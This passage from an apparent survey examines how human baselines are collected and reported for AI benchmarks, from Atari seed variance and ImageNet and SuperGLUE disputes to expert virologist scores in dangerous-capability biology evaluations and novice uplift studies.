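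*ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses five seeds and reports that its method ranks first by both IQM and median on 40 Atari games. It calls these games the full benchmark, although the usual set has 57. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, uses five seeds too and describes the IQM with bootstrap intervals as the "community accepted way" of establishing statistical significance.

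This small, unsystematic sample of papers suggests that the choice of statistics has improved more than the number of runs. Five seeds was already common in 2021, but Agarwal and colleagues found the intervals dependable at ten. *CRAX* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents that must also respect safety limits, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured how far the 95% interval extended on either side of the average score. The distance was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to tell which method was best. The paper used ten for its main results and noted that going beyond five brought little benefit on most tasks.

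Whether five is enough depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For two methods with the same number of runs each, a standard formula gives

runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the reinforcement learning used in the later training of language models, calculates how many seeds its own experiments would need for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so establishing a gain of 5 points would take 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points would take 44, and a gain of 2 points would take 99. Many published gains are around 2 points, and the guide concedes that most of its own earlier gains would not have passed this test.

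Tanaka and Mahmood object that a confidence interval for the IQM shows only how precisely a study has measured a method's typical performance. The interval narrows as researchers add runs, even if the runs remain as scattered as before. Someone who can train only one agent needs to know how badly a single run might turn out, so Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs on each task. This is sound advice, but five seeds are too few to estimate those percentiles well.

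### When seed noise threatens a superhuman claim

Seed noise affects comparisons between methods the most, because successive methods often differ only slightly. If two methods each have five runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 13 points, so a gap much smaller than 25 points could be luck. Larger gaps are more reliable. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiment, DQN and Rainbow runs varied about equally, but near-worst runs of Rainbow generally did better than near-best runs of DQN, so no plausible choice of seeds would reverse the order on those five games.

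The lead over the human tester is often larger still. DQN's score on Breakout was 1,327% of the human baseline. If its true average were 100%, the standard deviation across runs would have to be over 1,000 percentage points for the best of five to reach that score. Seed noise and selection may have distorted the exact figure, but they are very unlikely to have produced the lead.

The risk is greater when the margin is small. DQN scored 79% on Ice Hockey and 78% on Q\*bert, just above the 75% threshold for "human-level", and a different seed might have put either game below it. In Skiing, even a perfect run scores only 108%, so an agent can beat the human tester by at most 8 percentage points.

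A claim about all 57 games depends on the weakest result. Agent57's 5th percentile was 116%, so about three games were at or below that level. Its published scores were also peaks reached during training, and selecting peaks matters most for games this close to the human baseline. Kapturowski and colleagues tested how much MEME's count of games above the baseline depended on its seeds by drawing three of the six runs for each game, 10,000 times. After 200 million frames, the count was usually between 53 and 55. After a billion frames, it was 57 in nearly every draw, despite the very wide spread on Bank Heist. More seeds would reduce the uncertainty in the agent's results, but not in a baseline that came from one tester.

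## How human scores are collected for today's benchmarks

Researchers now test most AI models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks include a human score beside the models' scores. Like the Atari tester's score, the human score depends on who took the test and under what conditions. To measure how much the conditions matter, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked people the same picture questions in four ways and compared their answers with those of 20 vision-language models.

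### The same questions under four conditions

Kang and colleagues drew 96 questions at random from each of ten sets of benchmark questions about pictures, 960 in all. The questions originally had two to five possible answers. For the main test, they kept only the correct answer and one wrong one, so that guessing would score 50% on every set.

The 153 participants gave 35,136 answers. One hundred took the main test online, 20 took it in a laboratory, and 33 took a later online version with the original answer options. The online participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Those in the main test earned $14 an hour and answered 240 questions each, with regular attention checks. They also resized a box on the screen to match a credit card, so the researchers could control the size of the pictures on each monitor.

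The picture either stayed on screen until the participant chose to continue or vanished after 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist of a scene but usually too short to move the eyes. The question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it. The table shows the online participants' accuracy in the main test and the number of models that scored higher.

| Condition | Viewing time | Question shown first | Human accuracy | Models above people, of 20 |
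|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | No | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% | 6 |

Seven models therefore score above humans in the glimpse condition but below humans in the guided-search condition, although the models and questions are the same. Human scores in the two conditions differ by 14 points overall, with gaps ranging from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a caption fits a picture, to 24.4 on RealWorldQA.

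An 80-millisecond limit is harsh, and benchmarks probably seldom impose one. Between the two conditions with unlimited time, only one model beats people in one but not the other, and it leads the free-viewing score by 0.1 points. The experiment shows how far a human score can move, but the reversed results for seven models likely exaggerate the effect of ordinary differences in viewing conditions. Viewing conditions also matter little for the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 93.5% and beat people in all of them.

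The answer format is a more ordinary difference, but its effect was at least as large. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options on 192 questions, human accuracy in guided search fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, and the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26 percentage points. A human score from two-option questions would be a poor reference for a model choosing among five.

### Published scores that the experiment could not reproduce

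Three of the benchmarks came with a published human score.

| Benchmark | Published human score | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 60.6% |

The Winoground scores nearly agree. On MMVP, the published figure is 13 points higher even though its scoring was stricter, since people had to answer both questions in a pair correctly. On V*, which asks about small details in large pictures, the gap is 38 points. The comparisons are approximate because the published scores cover all of each benchmark's questions in their original format. But people in the new study chose between only two options, which should have made the questions easier.

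The most likely explanation for V* is that people could not see the details. The pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants could not zoom in. V* and two other benchmarks with real-world or high-resolution pictures supplied only 30% of all questions, but 76% of those that the stronger models answered correctly and most people in guided search missed. The guided-search score therefore probably understates how well people can do such tasks, and some of the six models' lead over people may come from the display. Kang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a ceiling on human performance.

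### What 101 benchmark papers report

The same team checked 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks, taken from a widely used testing toolkit as it stood in January 2026. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers verified every entry. Of the 101 papers, 52 report no human baseline, and another 28 give a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper states a time limit for its human participants, and only one, the V* paper, gives the screen resolution.

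Kang and colleagues caution that this gap in documentation is not evidence of poorly controlled studies. The original researchers may have worked carefully, and the three published scores above were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks, which a score of 98.95% does well. But that score is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is superhuman, because the reader cannot tell what the people were allowed to do.

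### ImageNet

There was a similar dispute in image recognition several years earlier. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a program must sort into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives error rates for two people. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program that year, got about 6.8% of the first person's images and 5.8% of the second's wrong, so it was less accurate than the first person but more accurate than the second.

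The 5.1% became the well-known human baseline, and claims of superhuman accuracy followed in early 2015. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) revised the scoring before measuring human accuracy again. The 2014 baseline allowed five guesses per image. ImageNet has exactly five classes of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of scoring. Allowing only one guess can mark valid answers wrong, because ImageNet lists one correct label per image and about a fifth of the images have several. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a mouse and a mug. Three of the researchers spent three months judging 182,597 answers from 72 models, and the team then counted any valid label as correct. Compared with this standard, one-guess scoring had typically understated a model's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, and five-guess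 scoring had overstated it by 7.4.

Five people then trained for two months. They practised on groups with similar-looking classes, such as terriers and monkeys, wrote a guide to the classes, and got help from a dog-show judge. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the paper's authors had built earlier by nearly the same method. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, and sometimes as long as 40 minutes.

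| Accuracy, any valid label | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Average of the five | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Highest of the five | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |

On ImageNet, the best model of 2020 beat two of the five people and lost to three. On the newer images it lost to all five, because its accuracy fell by 5.9 points while each person's stayed within one point. The models of early 2015 were 3 to 9 points less accurate than these five people, so the first superhuman claims do not hold against trained labellers. They may still hold against untrained people, few of whom could tell 118 dog breeds apart. Even the trained group found animals hard, and of the ten images that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. On inanimate objects, all five beat the best model.

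All five labellers co-wrote the paper, and three of them had already reviewed the test images. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises against using members of the research team as participants. Shankar and colleagues explain that it was hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images. Memory of the answers is unlikely to explain the result, because the three reviewers did not look at the images for six months before training began, and the two labellers who had not reviewed them scored 95.7% and 97.3%.

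Later researchers kept the new scoring. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), for example, closely follows Shankar and colleagues' recommendations for calculating accuracy. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed every remaining mistake. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises such work as finding that nearly half of the apparent errors were valid alternative labels, but about 40% were mistakes that human reviewers could readily identify. Correcting the benchmark therefore raised the models' scores and left a clearer list of real failures.

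### Language understanding

SuperGLUE is a set of English language tasks. In the original paper, *SuperGLUE* (2019), the best programs trailed people by nearly 20 points. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says that a Microsoft model called DeBERTa had since scored 90.3, compared with 89.8 for the "human baselines", but that this did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where the human scores came from (NLU stands for natural language understanding). The best systems by then beat people on six of the ten tasks. Almost everywhere, however, the systems had answered the full test and the people only a small part of it. For six tasks, the human score came from 100 questions each. On one of these, a yes-or-no reading test called BoolQ, that was 3% of the test. People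 scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

so the system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be luck in which questions people received. DeBERTa's overall lead of half a point was smaller still.

Pay also varied, from $23.75 an hour for workers on BoolQ to $3.60 for those on ReCoRD, another reading task. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead on ReCoRD, though nobody repeated the test at a higher wage. They also found wrong answers in the official key. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The key lists the answer as true, even though the accompanying passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful reader loses a point here, while a system can gain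 one by learning misleading patterns that its training data shares with the test.

Some of the faults raised the human score. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human answer was a majority vote, often among five workers. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A system that scores below this baseline may therefore still be better than any one worker. The first version of SQuAD, a reading test in which people mark the answer in a passage, had a fault that lowered the human score. The researchers took one worker's answer as the human attempt and treated the other workers' answers as correct, so a person who marked a slightly longer phrase than the others could count as wrong.

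Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance in language models. They added that without a proper comparison, nobody could claim that people were better either.

Wrong or doubtful answer keys remain a problem. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave questions from nine benchmarks to 117 people, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen subjective subjects such as morality and humour, and asked for ratings on a sliding scale rather than a choice of answers, so agreement would probably be higher on factual tests. But on subjective questions like these, a model can outscore people by agreeing with whoever wrote the key. *Quantifying construct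 validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) still describes language models as "superhuman" on many benchmarks, meaning that they exceed average human accuracy.

### What a human baseline must state

Each of these disputes turned on a detail that readers needed in order to interpret the human score.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who the people were, and how many | The two original ImageNet labellers had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0% |
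| How researchers recruited, trained and paid them | ImageNet practice ranged from 100 images to two months of study, and SuperGLUE pay from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour |
| How much time they had, and which tools | Unlimited viewing with the question shown first raised accuracy on picture questions by 14 points over a glimpse |
| Whether they had the same questions, answer options and scoring as the model | People answered 3% of the BoolQ test, and extra answer options cost people 16 to 21 points on picture questions |
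| How widely their scores varied | Shankar and colleagues' five labellers ranged from 91.9% to 97.3% |

DeepMind's Atari baseline, which came from a single games tester, is better documented than most of the baselines in Kang and colleagues' audit, but the last entry requires more than one person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests, covers most of the same details.

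Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing each person's answers. Readers can then calculate the best, worst and average scores, or replace a majority vote with an average. An average of the two labellers' scores would not have shown that GoogLeNet beat one and lost to the other.

The conclusions a score can support also depend on who was tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. This would be far more informative than a single average. But outperforming 99% of such a sample on a chemistry test would be little evidence of how the system compares with chemists, who might make up less than 1% of the sample.

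Recruiting such samples is expensive. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to avoid the cost by asking a language model to estimate how the world's population would do from one group's results. They report low errors when they predict a full sample from its subgroups, but they cannot check the worldwide estimates in this way. Kang and colleagues had less success when they asked 12 models to predict people's answers under each viewing condition. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points across conditions, compared with 14 for people.

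### Equal conditions and realistic conditions

Even when researchers describe their test conditions fully, they still have to decide what those conditions should be. The conditions varied widely across three benchmarks from 2026. In *AwarenessBench*, 36 students and engineers worked alone for up to five hours, without search engines or AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 424 online workers could use search engines and AI, provided they did not rely on AI alone, and averaged about three minutes a question. In *AppSci-Bench*, two people built software within a soft limit of four hours, with help from an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8.

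*AppSci-Bench* presents its human scores as a response to the shortage of "non-AI baselines", but the people it tested used the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger of the two people beat the agent on most tasks. That result helps an employer who wants to know whether a person still adds anything to the model, but it does not show how the agent compares with an unaided programmer.

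Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, answer format and tools. They also want to test AI systems as people use them, with their built-in tools, and they acknowledge that the two aims can conflict. For example, if a system can search the internet during a history test, people should be able to search too, but the test then no longer measures memory. Barring both from searching would measure memory, but under conditions that few people or systems face at work.

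Identical rules can also affect people and models differently. Kang and colleagues gave participants and models the same pictures, but a person needs to zoom in to see a tiny object on a small screen, and a model may not. Instructions raise the same problem. Psychologists usually give people a few practice questions, whereas researchers often test language models without any examples. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) reports that models trained to follow instructions largely matched human behaviour when they had examples and fell short when they had none. Researchers could make the rules equal by taking the practice questions away from people or by giving the models examples. Giving examples is closer to how people learn, since they seldom learn a task without practice.

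The choice of test conditions should therefore depend on the claim. Researchers need conditions that isolate a particular ability, such as memory or eyesight, to support a claim about it, even if those conditions are artificial. If they claim that a model can do someone's job, they should compare it with people who have their usual tools, time and training. Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human reference for picture questions because it is closest to how researchers test the models. Where small details matter, they advise letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

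## Expert baselines in biology tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs and who may use it. In biology, the human baseline usually comes from trained specialists, because the main worry is that a model could give their knowledge to people without their training. A baseline that is too low makes models look dangerous too early, but a dangerous model can look safe if the baseline is too high.

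### How safety policies use "expert-level"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It passes the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

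CB-1 concerns how much a model helps a novice, while CB-2 concerns whether it can stand in for a top expert. Neither definition contains a test score, so Anthropic connects tests to the thresholds by deciding which result on each test counts as notable. On a virology test from 2025, a result is notable if the model scores at least 22.1%, the experts' average.

Other developers have similar policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, including harm from biological weapons. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests, both OpenAI and Anthropic regard a model as high-risk if it could help a malicious novice develop such weapons. The standard adds that people often treat expert-level performance as the mark of high competence.

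When Anthropic judges that a model may have CB-1 capabilities, it adds filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who can be exempt from the filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. It treats Mythos 5.1 this way, although it says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold. These precautions also limit legitimate work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable hands dual-use requests, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, to a weaker model, so Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

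The consequences of a poor baseline depend on how developers use the test. The STREAM standard distinguishes results that "rule in" a capability from results that "rule out" one. A model that fails an easy written test very probably can't give expert help in a laboratory, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. When developers use a test to rule out danger, a low expert score makes the test more cautious, because models exceed the score sooner and then face more testing or restrictions. The same low score is much more misleading when used to claim that a model has surpassed experts.

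### The virology test

Researchers mainly from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well AI models can help with practical laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that troubleshooting depends on experience that people pass on in conversation and seldom write down.

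Virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research, and just under six years on average, wrote the questions from their own laboratory experience. The 68 contributors supplied more than 500. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and the test's developers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with a picture. The developers also excluded a small amount of material they considered too hazardous.

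For the human baseline, expert virologists answered questions matched to the areas where they said they were most competent. They averaged 22.1%, and every model in the table below scored higher.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Rank among experts, on each expert's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
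| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | Better than 94% of experts |

The widely quoted comparison sets o3's score of 43.8% on the whole test against the experts' average of 22.1% on selected parts of it. The last column is a better comparison because o3 and each expert answered the same questions. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it dates to February 2024, more than a year before the test came out.

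The test's makers had good reasons to think the comparison was fair. A virologist who works on one group of viruses may know little about methods for another, so a random selection of questions would have understated what specialists know. The experts instead chose their own fields, while the models had to cover all of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything they found helpful except language models and colleagues. They had not seen the questions before. Several specialists working in their own fields with reference material are a much stronger baseline than DeepMind's single Atari tester.

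### What an expert score of 22% can mean

The scoring partly explains why experts got only 22% on a test of their own subject. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no false ones to get any credit. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

Suppose that every question has five statements and that a person judges each one correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then

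score = p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

and the reported scores translate as follows. The first row comes from a group of novices that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Test-taker | Questions fully correct | Single statements correct, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet access | 5.1% | 55% |
| Experts | 22.1% | 74% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 85% |

In this example, the experts judge about three-quarters of the statements correctly and o3 does 11 percentage points better. o3 still ranks higher, but "twice the expert score" reflects a fairly modest difference in how often each is right. Strict scoring is defensible because one wrong step can ruin an experiment, but it means the experts' 22% score is not the share of virology problems on which an expert can give useful advice.

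The experts' score also depends on their working alone. In practice, according to SecureBio, virologists show pictures of their cells to several colleagues and ask for advice. If five equally good experts voted on each statement in the example above, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 88% of the time and the panel would get about 54% of the questions fully correct, well above o3's score. The real gain would be smaller, since people with similar training make similar mistakes, but even half of it would bring the panel close to o3. Testing experts individually shows that o3 is a better adviser than one expert, but not how it compares with a laboratory of experts who consult each other.

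SecureBio interprets the test as a measure of how well someone can find the consensus of experts, since the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. It was surprised that individual experts were so poor at this, and suggests that the models have absorbed "the wisdom of the crowd" from papers, forums and patents. It also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, which made it question how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

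Different explanations for the low score predict different results in further tests.

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The problems are hard | Experts' wrong answers are scattered, and more experienced experts do better |
| The scoring is strict | Experts' scores rise sharply when partly correct answers earn credit |
| Experts had too little time or reason to try | Scores rise with longer sessions or bonuses for correct answers |
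| The matched fields were still too broad | Experts do much better on methods they use regularly |
| The answer key is wrong or disputed | Most experts choose the same "wrong" answer |

The novices with internet access and ample time scored 5.1%, less than a quarter of the experts' average. Experts who clicked through the questions carelessly would be unlikely to score that much higher than the novices, so the baseline reflects specialist knowledge. But this comparison can't show how much better the experts would have done with a whole afternoon for each question.

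The descriptions of the baseline have also become more generous over time, as they did for the Atari tester. Anthropic calls the virologists "world-class experts" on its page about dangerous-capability research, while SecureBio calls them "expert virologists". SecureBio does report the experience of the question writers, who needed only one year of graduate research to take part. Outscoring people like these is evidence that a model can match trained practitioners, but much weaker evidence that it can match the handful of leading specialists in the CB-2 threshold.

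### "Twice as well as experts" on another scale

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, with ten runs of each benchmark. On the text-only questions from the virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 performed "twice as well" as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult benchmarks, including one on planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA.

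A ratio of two scores is only one way to express the gap. Justen also uses a scale on which the expert score is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

position = (model − expert) / (1 − expert)

For o3 on the full virology test, this gives

(0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221) = 0.217 / 0.779 = 0.28

so o3 has covered 28% of the distance from the experts' average to a perfect score. Put differently, it makes 28% fewer errors, since it gets 56.2% of the questions wrong and the experts get 77.9% wrong. The same two scores therefore support both "twice as good" and "about a quarter fewer mistakes".

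The two measures can rank results in opposite ways. If experts scored 80% on a test and a model scored 90%, the model's score would be only 1.1 times theirs, but its position would be 0.5 because it made half as many errors. Ratios exaggerate a model's lead most on tests where people score badly, such as the Atari games in which the tester barely beat random play. Justen's scale avoids this, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible. Justen found that scores on several older benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because of errors in the answer keys. If errors in a tenth of the virology key limited the best possible score to 90%, o3's position would be 0.32.

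Neither calculation can correct for a weak baseline. If experts with more time or help had scored 35%, o3's ratio would fall from 2.0 to about 1.3 and its position from 0.28 to 0.14.

### What model reports say about their experts

Most readers encounter an expert baseline in the system card or model report that a developer publishes about a new model. STREAM therefore requires the details of the baseline to appear there, even if the makers of the test have already published them elsewhere. The report should give the basic facts about who took the test and how, along with any feature of recruitment that could bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. It should also give the uncertainty in the experts' score and any difference between their test and the model's, for instance if they answered only questions in their own field. For full marks, it should say how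 the experts were motivated and how long they spent on a typical question.

In the standard's invented example of good reporting, fifteen experts with named specialties get eight hours and unrestricted internet access apart from AI tools, and are paid $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. They average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Without the interval, a reader could not tell that a model's score of 65% would be inconclusive. The standard also warns that giving experts too little time, help or incentive can make the baseline artificially low and lead evaluators to overstate a model's risk.

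In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. For most of the tests, two of the researchers judged the report separately, then the whole team settled their differences. They also invited the companies to object. At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 of the 23 requirements that applied, and no report met any of the other seven. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's best performance, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusions.

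All three reports included some version of the virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' score but no intervals for their models' results. Google gave intervals but left out the experts' score, and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six biology and chemistry results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three and possibly level on the others. Readers of Google's report would have seen steady improvement but could not have known that the model had reached expert scores.

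Even that correction shows how easily baselines and scores become mismatched. Google had used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, while the experts had to find every true statement, as Reed and colleagues point out in a note to their chart. OpenAI's report on o3 also used the easier version, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version hid o3's improvement over o1, and anyone who compared 59% with the experts' 22% would have overstated o3's lead over them by 15 percentage points.

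Three reports from a few months of 2025 are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. But Anthropic's September 2026 card, though far longer than most scientific papers, gives only the experts' average of 0.221 for the virology test and omits the number of experts, their qualifications and their time limit. Anthropic says it described the test in earlier cards, but that doesn't count under STREAM's rule.

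The same card describes another baseline much better. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, designed a task in which participants study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the measurements for other sequences and design new ones. Since 2018, it has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Models had two hours of computing time, and Dyno graded people and models by the same rules. With results from 57 people, Anthropic can set one threshold at the 75th percentile and another at the best human result.

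Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 75th percentile on both parts of the task and the 90th percentile on prediction. One of its attempts beat the best person at prediction. This compares the best of eight attempts with the best of 57 people, so selection raises both scores. In a further experiment, models received reports of earlier attempts and had up to 24 hours. The people had no such help, so Anthropic rightly left their scores out of the charts for that experiment.

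The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models with SecureBio's experts. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, the experts' reference score is 31%, and all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%. On the virology questions without pictures, Beam scored 52% and the experts 21.1%. The report states that the experts on the pathogen test answered only questions in their own fields, which is one of the differences developers should disclose under STREAM.

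Every recent model scores so far above the experts that the question-answering tests no longer separate models that pass a threshold from models that don't. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test and the older Mythos 5 scored 0.59, a difference Anthropic did not treat as meaningful. A change in the testing software alone had moved Mythos 5's score from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.59 to 0.55.

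For the harder CB-2 judgement, Anthropic relies more on people who work with the model. Specialists in biology and chemistry tried to develop dangerous scenarios with its help and rated how much it added, from 0 for nothing beyond a web search to 4 for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 because it produces few new ideas, has poor strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that only specialists catch.

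These ratings are more relevant to the policy's question than quiz scores are, but they depend on who does the rating and how well that person uses the model. The chemists' ratings spanned most of the scale. In June 2026, Anthropic had already called the same decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### Novices at a computer

The CB-1 threshold is about people with basic training, so the most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. Zhang and colleagues ran one on eight sets of biology tasks, using models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with the models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience,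 mostly did one long computing task each, some with models and some without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | Not stated in the main results | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts could not use a model. The study shows that a novice with o3 can beat an unaided virologist on these questions. An expert with o3 might have beaten both, so the study doesn't show that the model removes the advantage of expertise.

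Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. They put adjusted accuracy at about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so the odds rise roughly fourfold, from about 0.05 to 0.21, while the share of correct answers rises about 3.4 times. The effect is still large, and the interval makes it very unlikely to be chance.

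The written tests relied on only ten novices, who were mostly paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave them little reason to cheat by using a model. It also gave them little reason to persist with hard questions when they had only a search engine, which could have lowered the comparison score and made the models look more helpful.

On most tests, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them. In molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice what novices scored with help from models. The models could provide the right answer, but novices often failed to get it from them or didn't trust it. The exception among the written tests was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Models gave no measurable help on one long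 virology task, for which every novice had received the key scientific paper. A model's own score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a person will do with its help.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in a laboratory rather than on a computer. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work without instruction on five tasks that represented the stages of producing a virus. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one.

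The trial's design avoids several faults in the question-answering comparisons. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. Those assigned to use models could choose any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 were among those available at the start, while GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks.

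The main outcome was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
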